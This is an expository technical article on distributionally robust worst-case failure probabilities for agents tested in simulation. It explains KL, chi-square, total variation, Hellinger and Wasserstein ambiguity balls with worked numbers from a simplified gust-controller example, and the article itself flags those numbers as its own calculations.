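# Distributionally robust bounds on rare failure probabilities: worst cases over sets of disturbance models

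## What is a worst-case failure probability over a set of disturbance models?

A distributionally robust bound on failure is the highest probability that a system will fail when the random conditions around it can follow any distribution in a stated set, rather than only the one its testers assumed. The idea comes from statistics, operations research and control theory. It matters for systems tested in simulation, such as autopilots and walking robots, because the simulator has to draw wind and sensor noise from some distribution, and nobody knows exactly which one is right.

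A *disturbance* is any random input to the agent's environment that the agent does not control, such as a gust, a noisy sensor reading or another agent's move. An *episode* is one complete run of the agent over a fixed number of time steps, and a *disturbance sequence* is the ordered list of disturbances in one episode. The *nominal model*, P, is the distribution of disturbance sequences that the simulator assumes. For a fixed agent, the disturbance sequence determines whether it fails. The *failure event*, A, is the set of sequences that make the agent fail, and the *nominal failure probability* is p = P(A).

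So p depends on both A and P. Whoever trained the agent determines A, and whoever wrote the simulator determines P. The claim "this agent fails once in a million episodes" is therefore about both the agent and the simulator.

### A controller that fails once in a million episodes

One small example can carry every bound discussed below. A learned controller flies for 100 time steps. A gust hits it at each step, and the nominal model draws the gusts independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The controller fails when the 100 gusts sum to more than 47.53. A sum of 100 such gusts has standard deviation 10, so failure requires a sum 4.753 standard deviations above average, and

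$$p = 1 - \Phi(4.753) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-6},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. There is also a geometric picture. Each sequence is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, with the windless episode at the origin. The failure event is everything beyond a flat boundary, a half-space, and the boundary lies 47.53/√100 = 4.753 from the origin.

This example is simplified so that almost everything can be calculated exactly. No real controller responds only to the sum of its gusts, and real failure events rarely have a flat boundary. All figures computed from the example, here and later, are original calculations based on these assumptions and don't come from published experiments.

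If real gusts average 0.1 instead of 0, their sum averages 10 and the same controller fails in about 87 episodes per million. This headwind would be hard to detect from the 100 gusts of a single episode. If each gust is instead standard normal but every pair has a correlation of 0.01, as a slow weather system might cause, the variance of the sum nearly doubles and the controller fails in about 380 episodes per million.

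### What testing can and cannot settle

Even the nominal failure probability is hard to estimate for learned agents. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who draws starting postures at random would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's whole training took. They also compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training, and random testing never found a failure in 36 of them. In general, confidence that a failure rate lies below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. For the gust controller that means at least a million, and a million episodes would still show no failures 37% of the time.

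They trained a network on data from earlier, clumsier versions of the agent to predict which starting postures tend to end in a fall. They then concentrated the tests on those postures and reweighted the results to keep the estimate unbiased. On the humanoid, this took 15,000 episodes to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. But that rate, p, is still defined for one fixed distribution of starting postures, P. The method deliberately excludes inputs from outside P and cannot show whether P was right.

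That second question matters most for rare failures, because they lie in the tail of P, where P has the least evidence behind it. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with 124 recorded failure times of lithium-ion batteries. A model fitted to the bulk of those records gives a probability of very early failure, but almost no records lie in that region to check it against. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) makes the same point about extreme losses and floods, where statisticians use a model to extrapolate past the range of their data. In the gust example, a flight with a sum above 47.53 would turn up once in a million recorded flights. No wind log of ordinary length could supply that figure, which comes from the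 normal formula and the assumption of independence.

### Taking the worst case over a set

The distributionally robust answer is to stop relying on P alone. The modeller chooses an *ambiguity set* 𝒰 of alternative distributions Q over disturbance sequences, with P among them, and computes the *worst-case failure probability*

$$q^* = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} Q(A).$$

The supremum is the highest value that Q(A) reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, as Q ranges over the set. The *inflation factor*, q*/p, measures how much the extra caution raises the bound relative to p. If the real distribution of disturbances belongs to 𝒰, the real failure probability is at most q*; otherwise, it may exceed q*.

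Most current work builds the set as a ball around the nominal model,

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : D(Q, P) \le r\,\},$$

where D is some distance between distributions and the *radius* r is the largest distance allowed. At r = 0 only P remains and q* = p.

The word "ambiguity" comes from economics, where it refers to unknown probabilities, while "risk" refers to known ones. The method is usually traced to Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed only the mean and variance of demand and looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with those two values. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) place the approach between two older ones. Stochastic programming assumes a single distribution. Robust optimization drops probabilities and guards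 against the worst single outcome, which would be useless here because the worst gust sequence brings down nearly any controller.

Control engineers had developed their own worst-case designs for systems with uncertain parameters, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted these to economic policy under a misspecified model, notably in a 2008 book. In finance the same concern is called model risk. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, propose measuring it by the largest expected loss over a set of plausible distributions near an estimated one. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, start from a baseline model and look for the largest error in a risk measurement that a limited deviation from that model could cause. Most of this literature goes on to choose a decision that does well in the worst case, but evaluating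 an existing agent requires only the inner part of that problem, which is finding the supremum over the set of models.

Scarf's kind of set, which fixes a mean and a variance, can give very pessimistic bounds. In the gust example, suppose the modeller knows only that the sum of the gusts has mean 0 and variance 100. The worst distribution with those values makes the controller fail 4.2% of the time, about 42,000 times the nominal rate. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such sets always include implausible distributions and do not shrink to a point as more data is collected. Balls with an adjustable radius came into use partly for that reason.

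### Measuring distance between disturbance models

A ball needs a distance, and two families dominate. The first starts from the *likelihood ratio* L(x) = dQ/dP(x), which is how many times more probable the sequence x is under the alternative than under the nominal model. An *f-divergence* averages a convex function f of this ratio, with f(1) = 0, under the nominal model:

$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(L)].$$

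Different choices of f give the familiar members of the family.

- *KL divergence* takes f(t) = t log t, which gives D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log L]. It is the average log likelihood ratio when the alternative is true, so it reflects how quickly data from Q would give P away. Swapping the arguments gives a different quantity and a different ball; Q comes first throughout.
- *Chi-square divergence* takes f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(L − 1)²]. Squaring makes a few very large ratios expensive.
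- *Total variation* takes f(t) = ½|t − 1|. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and P give to any one event.

*Rényi divergence* is a close relative with an adjustable order α, here greater than 1:

$$D_\alpha(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_P[L^\alpha].$$

A higher order α penalises large likelihood ratios more. The Rényi divergence tends to KL divergence as α falls to 1, except in pathological cases. It equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2 and approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α goes to infinity. Birrell and colleagues divide the definition used here by a further α. They favour Rényi divergences for rare events because KL divergence constrains only the average of the log ratio, not its extremes.

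*Wasserstein distance* works differently. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand, one of which has to be reshaped into the other. A transport plan π specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W(Q,P) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\|X - Y\|, \qquad X \sim Q,\; Y \sim P.$$

The Wasserstein distance between two disturbance models is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one model into the other. Here, the distance between gust sequences is the ordinary straight-line distance. Other versions average a higher power of that distance and then take the corresponding root.

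The headwind and the correlated gusts give these definitions some numbers.

| | Headwind of 0.1 per gust | Correlation of 0.01 between gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million episodes | 87 | 380 |
| KL divergence | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Chi-square divergence | 1.72 | 6.12 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.00 | about 0.33 |

The correlated gusts are closer to the simulator's model than the headwind is under KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance, even though they make the controller fail more than four times as often. Chi-square and Rényi divergence reverse the order, because correlation makes a small group of extreme sequences vastly more probable and these two distances give such increases a lot of weight. A KL ball of radius 0.3 would include the correlated gusts but not the headwind, while a chi-square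 ball of radius 3 would include the headwind but not the correlated gusts. The choice of distance therefore helps determine which simulator errors the bound covers.

### Reweighting old outcomes or moving to new ones

An f-divergence depends on a sequence only through its likelihood ratio, so it ignores how similar two sequences are. The alternatives in its ball reweight P, making some sequences more common and others less. For KL, chi-square and Rényi divergence of order above 1, the divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to outcomes that P rules out, so no finite radius admits Q. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) counts this as a defect, because the ball then leaves out too many relevant distributions. Total variation is an exception, because its f grows only in proportion to the ratio and the penalty for new outcomes stays finite.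 Kuhn and colleagues report that many authors exclude distributions with new outcomes from total variation balls anyway.

To see how much this can matter, replace the normal gusts with a simulator that replays 10,000 recorded gust sequences, none of which makes the controller fail. Now p = 0, and q* = 0 for a KL ball of any size, since no reweighting of harmless sequences produces a harmful one. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, point to a related problem: if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around a finite sample has zero probability of containing it, however large the radius. (They still find KL the best choice for estimating averages cautiously from data, so a ball can miss the truth and be useful for some purposes.)

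With a Wasserstein ball around the same 10,000 recordings, by contrast, q* is above zero at any positive radius. The largest sum among the recordings would be somewhere near 37, which puts that sequence about 1.05 from the failure boundary, and an alternative distribution can move a little of its probability across. The size of q* depends on how much probability lies close to failure, so the Wasserstein calculation uses the *inflated failure set*, meaning all disturbance sequences within a given distance of the failure event. In the running example, the set inflated by a distance of 1 contains every sequence with a sum above 37.53.

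This freedom can make the worst case conservative, as Birghila and colleagues found for the Wasserstein distance with heavy-tailed losses, whose extreme values become rarer only slowly. With ordinary distance and a radius δ, the worst-case probability of exceeding a high level x shrinks only like δ/x, no matter how much faster the nominal tail falls. The f-divergence bounds kept more of the nominal tail's shape. The 2016 paper, however, compared worst-case distributions in a numerical test and judged the Wasserstein ones more realistic.

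I don't read these as contradictory findings, since they concern different problems.

The choice of distance depends on what the modeller distrusts about P. Reweighting works well if the concern is that storms are more frequent than P assumes. If the simulator may lack certain gust patterns altogether, only a distance that lets probability move to outcomes P rules out can represent that error.

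## How is the bound calculated for an f-divergence ball?

For an f-divergence ball, q* can be calculated from two numbers, p and the radius r, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions of 100-gust sequences.

### Reducing gust sequences to two coins

Any alternative Q in the ball has a failure probability q = Q(A). If we record only whether each episode failed, and nothing about the gusts, the record is "failed" with probability p under P and q under Q. Having less information makes it harder to tell Q from P. Every f-divergence has a matching property, called the *data processing inequality*: merging outcomes never increases the divergence.

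For a coin the proof is short. Under P, the likelihood ratio L averages q/p over the failure event and (1 − q)/(1 − p) over all other sequences. Because f is convex, the average of f(L) over either set is at least as large as f applied to the average of L there, which is Jensen's inequality. Adding the two sets, weighted by their nominal probabilities, gives

$$D_f(Q\|P)\ \ge\ p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)+(1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right) =: d_f(q,p).$$

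The right-hand side, d_f(q, p), is the f-divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with parameters q and p. Every Q in the ball must therefore satisfy d_f(q, p) ≤ r, which limits how large q can be.

The cap is also attainable. Take the distribution whose likelihood ratio is exactly q/p everywhere on the failure event and exactly (1 − q)/(1 − p) everywhere else. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality, so this distribution has failure probability q and divergence d_f(q, p), the smallest that any distribution with that failure probability can have. Hence

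$$q^* = \max\{\,q\in[p,1] : d_f(q,p)\le r\,\}.$$

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) prove the same reduction in *Robust Validation* by resampling. They draw an outcome, note only which side of a threshold it falls on, and replace it with a fresh draw from P on that side. This leaves P unchanged and turns any Q into its two-level version, so by the data processing inequality the two-level version is at least as close to P as Q is. They wanted the lowest probability that a classifier's set of candidate labels contains the right one, so their formula has a minimum where this one has a maximum. Their proof assumes that f grows faster than linearly, which rules out total variation. For 0 < p < 1 the coin formula holds without that assumption, because the data processing inequality still applies when Q allows outcomes that P excludes.

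The function d_f(q, p) is zero at q = p and convex in q, so it never falls as q rises from p to 1, and bisection can find q*, the point where it crosses the radius. If d_f(1, p) is within the radius, then q* = 1 and the bound is trivial. For KL divergence, d_f(1, p) = ln(1/p), a threshold that also appears in Hu and Hong's *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For the gust controller, it is about 13.8.

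### What the worst-case disturbance model looks like

Suppose the modeller allows a KL radius of 0.05 around the gust simulator, a tenth of the divergence for the headwind of 0.1 per gust. Solving the coin equation with p = 10⁻⁶ gives a worst-case failure probability of q* ≈ 0.0064. The worst-case distribution makes each failing sequence about 6,430 times more probable than the simulator does and every other sequence about 0.6% less probable. One can sample from it by tossing a coin that lands on "failed" with probability 0.0064, then drawing episodes from the nominal simulator until one matches the coin's result.

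Real weather would not follow this worst-case distribution. Under it, a sequence whose gusts sum to 47.52 is slightly rarer than in the simulator, while one that sums to 47.54 is thousands of times more common. The jump is exactly at this controller's failure boundary, so retraining the controller would change the worst-case distribution. The bound is still correct because it covers every distribution in the ball, including this one, but q* often comes from a model that no meteorologist would propose.

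The size of the jump depends on the quantity being maximized as well as on the ball. Hu and Hong show that, over a KL ball, the distribution that maximizes the average of any quantity H is the nominal one multiplied by a factor proportional to e^{H/α}, where the constant α depends on the radius. When H is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the factor takes two values, which gives the two-level distribution again. When H is the sum of the gusts and the nominal model is normal, the factor varies smoothly and the worst distribution is still normal, with the same spread and a higher mean. With radius 0.05 around the gust simulator, the highest possible average sum is 3.16, reached by adding a steady headwind of about 0.03 to each gust. Under that headwind the controller fails 4.6 times in a million episodes, compared with about 6,400 under the two-level distribution from the same ball.

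The formula for q* does not include the agent or the number of time steps. For a given radius, two agents with the same p get the same bound, however complex they are and however long the episode is. This makes f-divergence balls convenient, because the tester needs only a good estimate of p, not access to the agent's internals or a description of the failure event. The length of the episode can still affect the bound through the radius, because small errors in the disturbance model at every step add up to a larger divergence over the whole sequence.

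### Formulas for particular distances

For KL divergence the coin condition is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=r,$$

and q* is its root above p. The equation has no solution in elementary functions, but bisection settles it in a few dozen steps.

The chi-square case does have a closed form. Putting f(t) = (t − 1)² into d_f gives (q − p)²/p + (q − p)²/(1 − p), which simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so

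$$q^* = p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}.$$

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a variable that equals 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, so the worst-case failure probability over a chi-square ball is √r of that variable's standard deviations above p. Definitions of chi-square divergence differ by a factor of two, so it is worth checking which one a published formula uses. Cauchois and colleagues define theirs with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², which puts an extra 2 under the square root.

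The total variation distance between two coins with probabilities p and q ≥ p is q − p, so q* = p + r, up to a maximum of 1. When a failure is so rare that p is much smaller than r, the bound is approximately r.

*Squared Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of probabilities, with f(t) = ½(√t − 1)². Between two coins it equals 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)). Substituting p = sin²a and q = sin²b turns this into 1 − cos(b − a), so the ball limits how far the angle can move:

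$$q^*=\sin^2\!\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p}+\arccos(1-r)\right),$$

as long as the total angle stays below a right angle, after which q* = 1. When p is tiny this is close to 2r − r², so here too the radius sets a floor under the bound.

The last set limits the likelihood ratio to λ, so no outcome can be more than λ times as probable as it is under P. This is also an f-divergence ball, with f equal to 0 up to λ and infinite above it. The coin condition becomes q/p ≤ λ, so q* = min(λp, 1).

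The table below applies each formula to the gust controller. The third column uses a round radius for each distance, but the radii are in different units, so this column gives little information about which distance is more cautious. In the last column, every ball is just large enough to include the same alternative, the headwind of 0.1 per gust, under which the true failure probability is 0.000087.

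| Distance | Formula for q* | q* at a round radius | q* when the ball just includes the headwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | root of the coin equation | 0.0064 at r = 0.05 | 0.051 at r = 0.50 |
| Chi-square | p + √(r p(1 − p)) | 0.00032 at r = 0.1 | 0.0013 at r = 1.72 |
| Total variation | p + r | 0.050001 at r = 0.05 | 0.38 at r = 0.38 |
| Squared Hellinger | sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − r)) | 0.020 at r = 0.01 | 0.22 at r = 0.12 |
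| Likelihood ratio at most λ | λp | 0.000002 at λ = 2 | no finite λ includes it |

All four divergence balls in the last column contain the headwind, and their bounds range from about 15 to more than 4,000 times the true failure rate under the headwind. A likelihood-ratio limit gives by far the tightest bound in the third column, but it excludes the headwind, because a headwind multiplies the probability of a gust sequence by a factor that grows without limit as the gusts get stronger.

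### The KL bound when failures are rare

The KL equation has no closed form, but a simple approximation shows what drives its root. Blanchet, Dolan and Lam (2014), in *Robust Rare-Event Performance Analysis with Natural Non-Convex Constraints*, studied the average of n independent random steps landing in a region away from its expected value. The nominal probability p of that event shrinks exponentially as n grows. If the KL radius η stays above some positive constant and grows more slowly than n, their theorem gives

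$$q^* = \frac{\eta}{\ln(1/p)}\,(1+o(1)),$$

where o(1) stands for an error that vanishes as n grows.

A simple mixture argument shows why to expect this form. Conditioning the nominal model on failure gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the nominal model is ln(1/p). KL divergence is convex, so a mixture with weight ε on this distribution and 1 − ε on the nominal model has divergence at most ε ln(1/p). A ball of radius η therefore contains the mixture with ε = η/ln(1/p), which fails with probability at least ε.

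The coin equation supplies the other half of the proof. For q ≥ p its second term lies between −q and 0, so the worst case satisfies

$$q^*\left(\ln\frac{q^*}{p}-1\right)\ \le\ \eta\ \le\ q^*\ln\frac{q^*}{p}.$$

When η is fixed and p goes to zero, q* must also go to zero, because the left-hand side would grow without limit if q* stayed above some positive level. By the mixture argument, q* is at least η/ln(1/p), so ln(1/q*) grows no faster than the logarithm of ln(1/p). This is negligible compared with ln(1/p), so ln(q*/p) behaves like ln(1/p). Both sides of the inequality then give q* ≈ η/ln(1/p). The same steps work if η grows slowly enough to remain small compared with ln(1/p). Blanchet and colleagues derive the result with a Lagrange multiplier, solving for the gap between the two levels of the likelihood ratio, and make the same approximations.

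Convergence is slow. With η = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 0.0036, while the exact value is 0.0064. An intermediate expression in the proof by Blanchet and colleagues, η/(ln η − ln p), gives a slightly closer 0.0046. Even at p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far below any failure rate that matters in practice, the simple formula is still about 4% too low.

The estimate η/ln(1/p) is always too low, because the mixture argument holds for every p and not only in the limit. It is useful for seeing how p and η trade off, but it is unsuitable for a safety certificate because it understates the worst case. The exact value takes little more work to compute. Starting from q = 0.0036 and repeatedly replacing q with η/(ln(q/p) − 1) gives 0.0070, 0.0064 and 0.0064 in the first three steps.

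### Robust constraints as stricter ordinary ones

Operations researchers found the same reduction while solving a design problem with a *chance constraint*, which requires a decision to satisfy some condition with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the risk level. For example, requiring the gust controller to fail in at most one episode in 10,000 is a chance constraint with α = 10⁻⁴. In the robust version, the constraint must hold under every distribution in the ball, which looks much harder to check.

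For f-divergence balls it is an ordinary chance constraint in disguise. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, show that the robust constraint at level α is equivalent to the nominal constraint at a stricter level α′. Hu and Hong obtain the result for KL by a different route. The coin formula makes it almost immediate: for a fixed radius, q* never falls as p rises, so requiring q* ≤ α is the same as requiring p to stay below some cutoff, and that cutoff is α′. For total variation α′ = α − r. For a chi-square ball, Jiang and Guan give

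$$\alpha' = \alpha-\frac{\sqrt{r^2+4r\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}-(1-2\alpha)\,r}{2(1+r)}\qquad(\alpha<\tfrac12),$$

and for KL the cutoff takes a one-dimensional search.

The size of α strongly affects how much stricter α′ has to be. Hu and Hong calculate that a 5% risk level becomes 2.5% for a KL radius of 0.01, 0.27% for a radius of 0.1, and about 4 in 100 billion for a radius of 1. They warn that the adjusted level can be extremely conservative when the radius is much larger than α.

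At failure rates acceptable for a flight controller, almost any KL radius is much larger than α. Guaranteeing at most one failure in 10,000 across a KL ball of radius 0.05 requires a nominal failure probability of about 10⁻²²². No test could confirm a probability that small, and no simulator is accurate enough to make it meaningful. The same guarantee requires a nominal rate of about one in ten million over a chi-square ball of radius 0.1, and one in 20,000 with a likelihood-ratio limit of 2. Over a total variation ball with a radius above 10⁻⁴, the guarantee is impossible however good the controller is.

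The adjustment can be mild at ordinary error rates. Cauchois and colleagues apply the same idea to a classifier's prediction sets, showing that a worst-case quantile over an f-divergence ball is an ordinary quantile at a stricter level. In their tests on ImageNet images, which aimed for 90% coverage and used chi-square radii estimated from data, the robust sets were not substantially larger than the standard ones. They found this slightly surprising given how many classes ImageNet has. A target miss rate of one in 10,000 does not leave as much room for this correction as one in ten.

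Since q* depends on the agent only through p and never decreases with p, the agent with the lowest nominal failure probability also has the lowest worst case. Hu and Hong prove this for KL balls, along with the converse that a choice which minimises the worst case also minimises the nominal probability, unless the radius is so large that every choice has q* = 1. They see this as an advantage because the robust problem needs no new algorithm. For safety testing it is also a limitation, because this kind of robust analysis can never reverse the original simulator's ranking of agents.

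Suppose a second controller flies perfectly except for a numerical bug that makes it crash whenever the fourth to ninth decimal places of the first gust are all zero. Under the nominal model, this happens about once in a million episodes. The second controller has the same p as the original, so every f-divergence ball gives the two the same q*. If real gusts reached the second controller rounded to three decimal places, each gust would change by at most 0.0005, but the controller would crash on every flight. No KL or chi-square ball includes the distribution of rounded gusts, because rounded sequences have zero probability under P.

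## How is the bound calculated for a Wasserstein ball?

Rounding every gust to three decimal places moves a gust sequence by about 0.003, so even a small Wasserstein ball contains the distribution of rounded gusts. Over such a ball, q* is 1 for the controller with the decimal-place bug and far lower for the original gust controller. The Wasserstein ball therefore distinguishes the two controllers, but p and the radius are no longer enough to calculate q*. The tester also has to know how far ordinary disturbance sequences lie from the failure event.

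### Spending the budget on near misses

The radius r limits how much probability can be moved from one sequence to another, and how far: the amount moved times the distance, summed over all moves, may not exceed r. The worst case is the set of moves within this limit that makes failure as likely as possible.

A plan need not move a sequence further than the nearest failing one. Each unit of probability moved into the failure event adds the same amount to q, so the plan should move the sequences nearest to failure first. The best plan therefore moves every sequence within some distance u of failure, leaves the rest where they are, and makes u as large as the ball's radius allows.

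Write d(x, A) for the distance from a sequence x to the nearest failing one. For the 1-Wasserstein distance, which averages plain distances, the width u* and the worst case satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[d(X,A);\ d(X,A)\le u^*\big]=r,\qquad q^*=P\big(d(X,A)\le u^*\big).$$

In the average on the left, sequences farther than u* count as zero. The probability on the right is the nominal probability of the inflated failure set, so one calculation under P replaces a search over infinitely many distributions. Blanchet and Murthy proved this in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) for closed failure events and a wide class of transport costs, including cases where each outcome is a continuous path. Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar result a few days later in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*.

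The proof uses a dual problem, which puts a price λ on each unit of distance:

$$q^*=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_P\big[(1-\lambda\, d(X,A))^+\big]\Big\},$$

where (·)⁺ replaces negative values with zero. One direction is easy to check. Suppose a plan within budget carries X to Y. If Y fails, the move covered at least d(X, A), so λ‖X − Y‖ + (1 − λd(X, A))⁺ is at least 1. If Y does not fail, the same expression is at least 0. Averaging over the plan shows that no distribution in the ball can beat the right-hand side, whatever λ is. The harder direction, which the theorem supplies, is that the best price closes the gap. At that price a sequence is worth moving when its distance is below 1/λ*, so u* = 1/λ*.

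If a lump of probability sits at exactly distance u*, the budget may be enough to move only part of it, and in the worst case, that part moves.

For the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances, Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, give the corresponding equation for the width when the nominal model is standard normal:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[d(X,A)^2;\ d(X,A)\le u^*\big]=r^2.$$

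The formula for q* stays the same for the 2-Wasserstein ball, which uses squared distances. Squaring penalizes long moves more heavily, so at equal radius this ball lies inside the 1-Wasserstein ball and never gives a higher q*.

### The gust controller in a Wasserstein ball

A gust sequence with sum s lies (47.53 − s)/10 from the failure boundary, and s/10 is standard normal under the simulator. The width equation becomes

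$$\int_{4.753-u^*}^{4.753}(4.753-z)^2\,\varphi(z)\,dz=r^2,$$

with φ the standard normal density. At a radius of 0.1 the solution is u* ≈ 2.03. The inflated failure set contains every sequence whose gusts sum to more than about 27.2, and its nominal probability is q* ≈ 0.0033, some 3,300 times p.

A small steady headwind has much less effect for the same radius. Raising the mean of every gust by 0.01 moves each sequence by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, which is the whole radius, yet the controller then fails only about 1.6 times in a million. The headwind moves every flight, and nearly all of them remain far from failure. The worst case leaves 99.67% of flights unchanged and moves the remaining 0.33% by roughly 1.75 each. A flight whose gusts sum to 30 gets an extra 0.175 on every gust, which brings it to the failure boundary. The resulting weather is no more believable than the worst case for a KL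 ball, because sums between 27.2 and 47.5 never occur and there is a spike of probability at 47.53.

Over a 1-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, q* is about 0.039. For both Wasserstein distances, the smallest ball that includes the headwind of 0.1 per gust has radius 1. The worst case over that ball is 0.11 for the 2-Wasserstein distance and 0.28 for the 1-Wasserstein distance. The KL ball that just reached the same headwind gave 0.051, so in this example being able to move probability makes the bound looser.

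The extra freedom can be worthwhile when the nominal model is the wrong kind of process. Blanchet and Murthy give the example of an insurer whose reserve grows with premiums and drops with each claim, and who is ruined if the reserve reaches zero within a fixed time. Actuaries often replace this jumping process with a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, because its ruin probability has a formula. No KL ball around the Brownian model contains the jumping process, whatever the ball's radius. Blanchet and Murthy tested heavy-tailed claims, where a few enormous claims could cause ruin, and estimated the radius of the Wasserstein ball from a sample of claims. Their reference value came from a separate approximation that becomes exact for large reserves. With an initial reserve of 250, the Brownian formula gave about a trillionth of the reference value, while the worst case over the Wasserstein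 ball was about 11 times the reference value. The worst case stayed between 10 and 15 times the reference value for every initial reserve they tried.

In that example, inflating the failure set has the same effect as reducing the insurer's reserve. The worst-case ruin probability with a reserve of 250 equals the Brownian ruin probability with a reserve of about 74. To keep the probability of ruin below 1%, the insurer needs a reserve of 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 under the worst case.

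### Working from recorded flights

Often the nominal model is a list of N recorded sequences, each with probability 1/N. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, restate the result for this case. They move the recordings to the unsafe set one at a time, starting with the nearest. If the budget runs out partway through a recording, they move only a fraction of its probability.

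Take five recorded flights and a 1-Wasserstein radius of 1. Moving a whole flight costs a fifth of its distance.

| Sum of gusts | Distance to failure | Cost of moving the whole flight | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.53 | 3.0 | 0.6 | all |
| 7.53 | 4.0 | 0.8 | half |
| 2.53 | 4.5 | 0.9 | none |
| −2.47 | 5.0 | 1.0 | none |
| −12.47 | 6.0 | 1.2 | none |

At a radius of 1, moving the nearest flight to failure uses 0.6 of the budget, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to move half of the next one. So q* = (1 + ½)/5 = 0.3, although none of the five flights failed. At a radius of 0.1, the budget covers only a sixth of the nearest flight, and q* = 0.033. The exact normal model gave 0.28 and 0.039 at these radii, which is closer agreement than one should expect from five flights. With so small a sample, the radius would also have to allow for sampling error.

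Chen and colleagues turn this into a test for chance constraints. The worst-case failure probability stays at or below a level α exactly when moving a fraction α of the recordings into failure, nearest first, shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at least the radius. For the five flights, a limit of 20% holds up to a radius of 0.6. In the earlier example of 10,000 harmless recordings, the nearest was about 1.05 from the boundary. Moving that one recording into failure gives a failure rate of one in 10,000 and shifts the distribution by only 1.05/10,000, so a guarantee at that level fails once the radius passes about 0.0001.

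The greedy rule uses only distances to failure, which are easy to compute when the boundaries are flat. If failure means w·x ≥ t for a weight vector w, the distance is (t − w·x)⁺ divided by a measure of the size of w. When several flat faces enclose the safe region, the distance to failure is the smallest of the distances to the faces. As Chen and colleagues recount, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had shown earlier that many worst-case problems over balls around a finite sample reduce to finite convex programs, provided the objective has suitable convexity properties. This result covers failure events with flat faces, or polytopes.

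The shape of a learned agent's failure event is rarely known, so the tester has to search for the nearest failing sequence. Any failing sequence found gives only an upper limit on the distance, because a closer one may exist. Overestimating the distance makes q* too low, which is the unsafe direction for an error.

### A bound in two terms

A cruder bound avoids solving for the width. Pick any distance R > 0 and let Q be a distribution within 1-Wasserstein distance r of P. The transport plan pairs each sequence Y drawn from Q with a sequence X drawn from P. If Y fails, either the plan moved it by at most R, and then X lay within R of failure, or the plan moved it by more than R. The average move is at most r, so by Markov's inequality the plan can move at most a fraction r/R of the probability further than R. Hence

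$$q^*\ \le\ P\big(d(X,A)\le R\big)+\frac{r}{R}\qquad\text{for every } R>0.$$

Campi, Caré and colleagues (2025) prove the bound this way in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*. It also follows from setting λ = 1/R in the dual formula and rounding (1 − d/R)⁺ up to 1 for every sequence within R of failure. The bound is loose because it treats these sequences as if moving them to failure used none of the Wasserstein budget.

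For the gust controller with r = 0.1, setting R = 1 gives a bound of 0.000087 + 0.1. The first term is the failure rate under the headwind of 0.1 per gust, since that headwind shifts every sequence by exactly 1. Setting R = 4 gives 0.23 + 0.025. The best R is close to 2.3 and gives 0.051, compared with the exact value of 0.039. For the 2-Wasserstein distance, the second term becomes r²/R², and the best bound is 0.0046, compared with an exact value of 0.0033.

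A tester can bound the first term from data because it is an ordinary probability under P. Campi and colleagues count the recorded points that have a failing neighbour within their perturbation region, add the few that determined the design, and convert the total into a risk bound with a chosen confidence. They tried this on wind-up-to-stall flights of a small remotely piloted NASA aircraft, fitting a band meant to contain the measured lift and treating any measurement outside it as a failure. They put the probability that some nearby measurement would fall outside the band at between 4.8% and 12%, and four flights held back from the fitting suggested 7.6%. With a band 18% wider, the upper limit fell to 2.9% and the estimate from the held-back flights to 1.4%. The estimate is rough because they obtained it by multiplying the observed miss rate by four. The trial checks only the first term,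 since it involved no Wasserstein radius.

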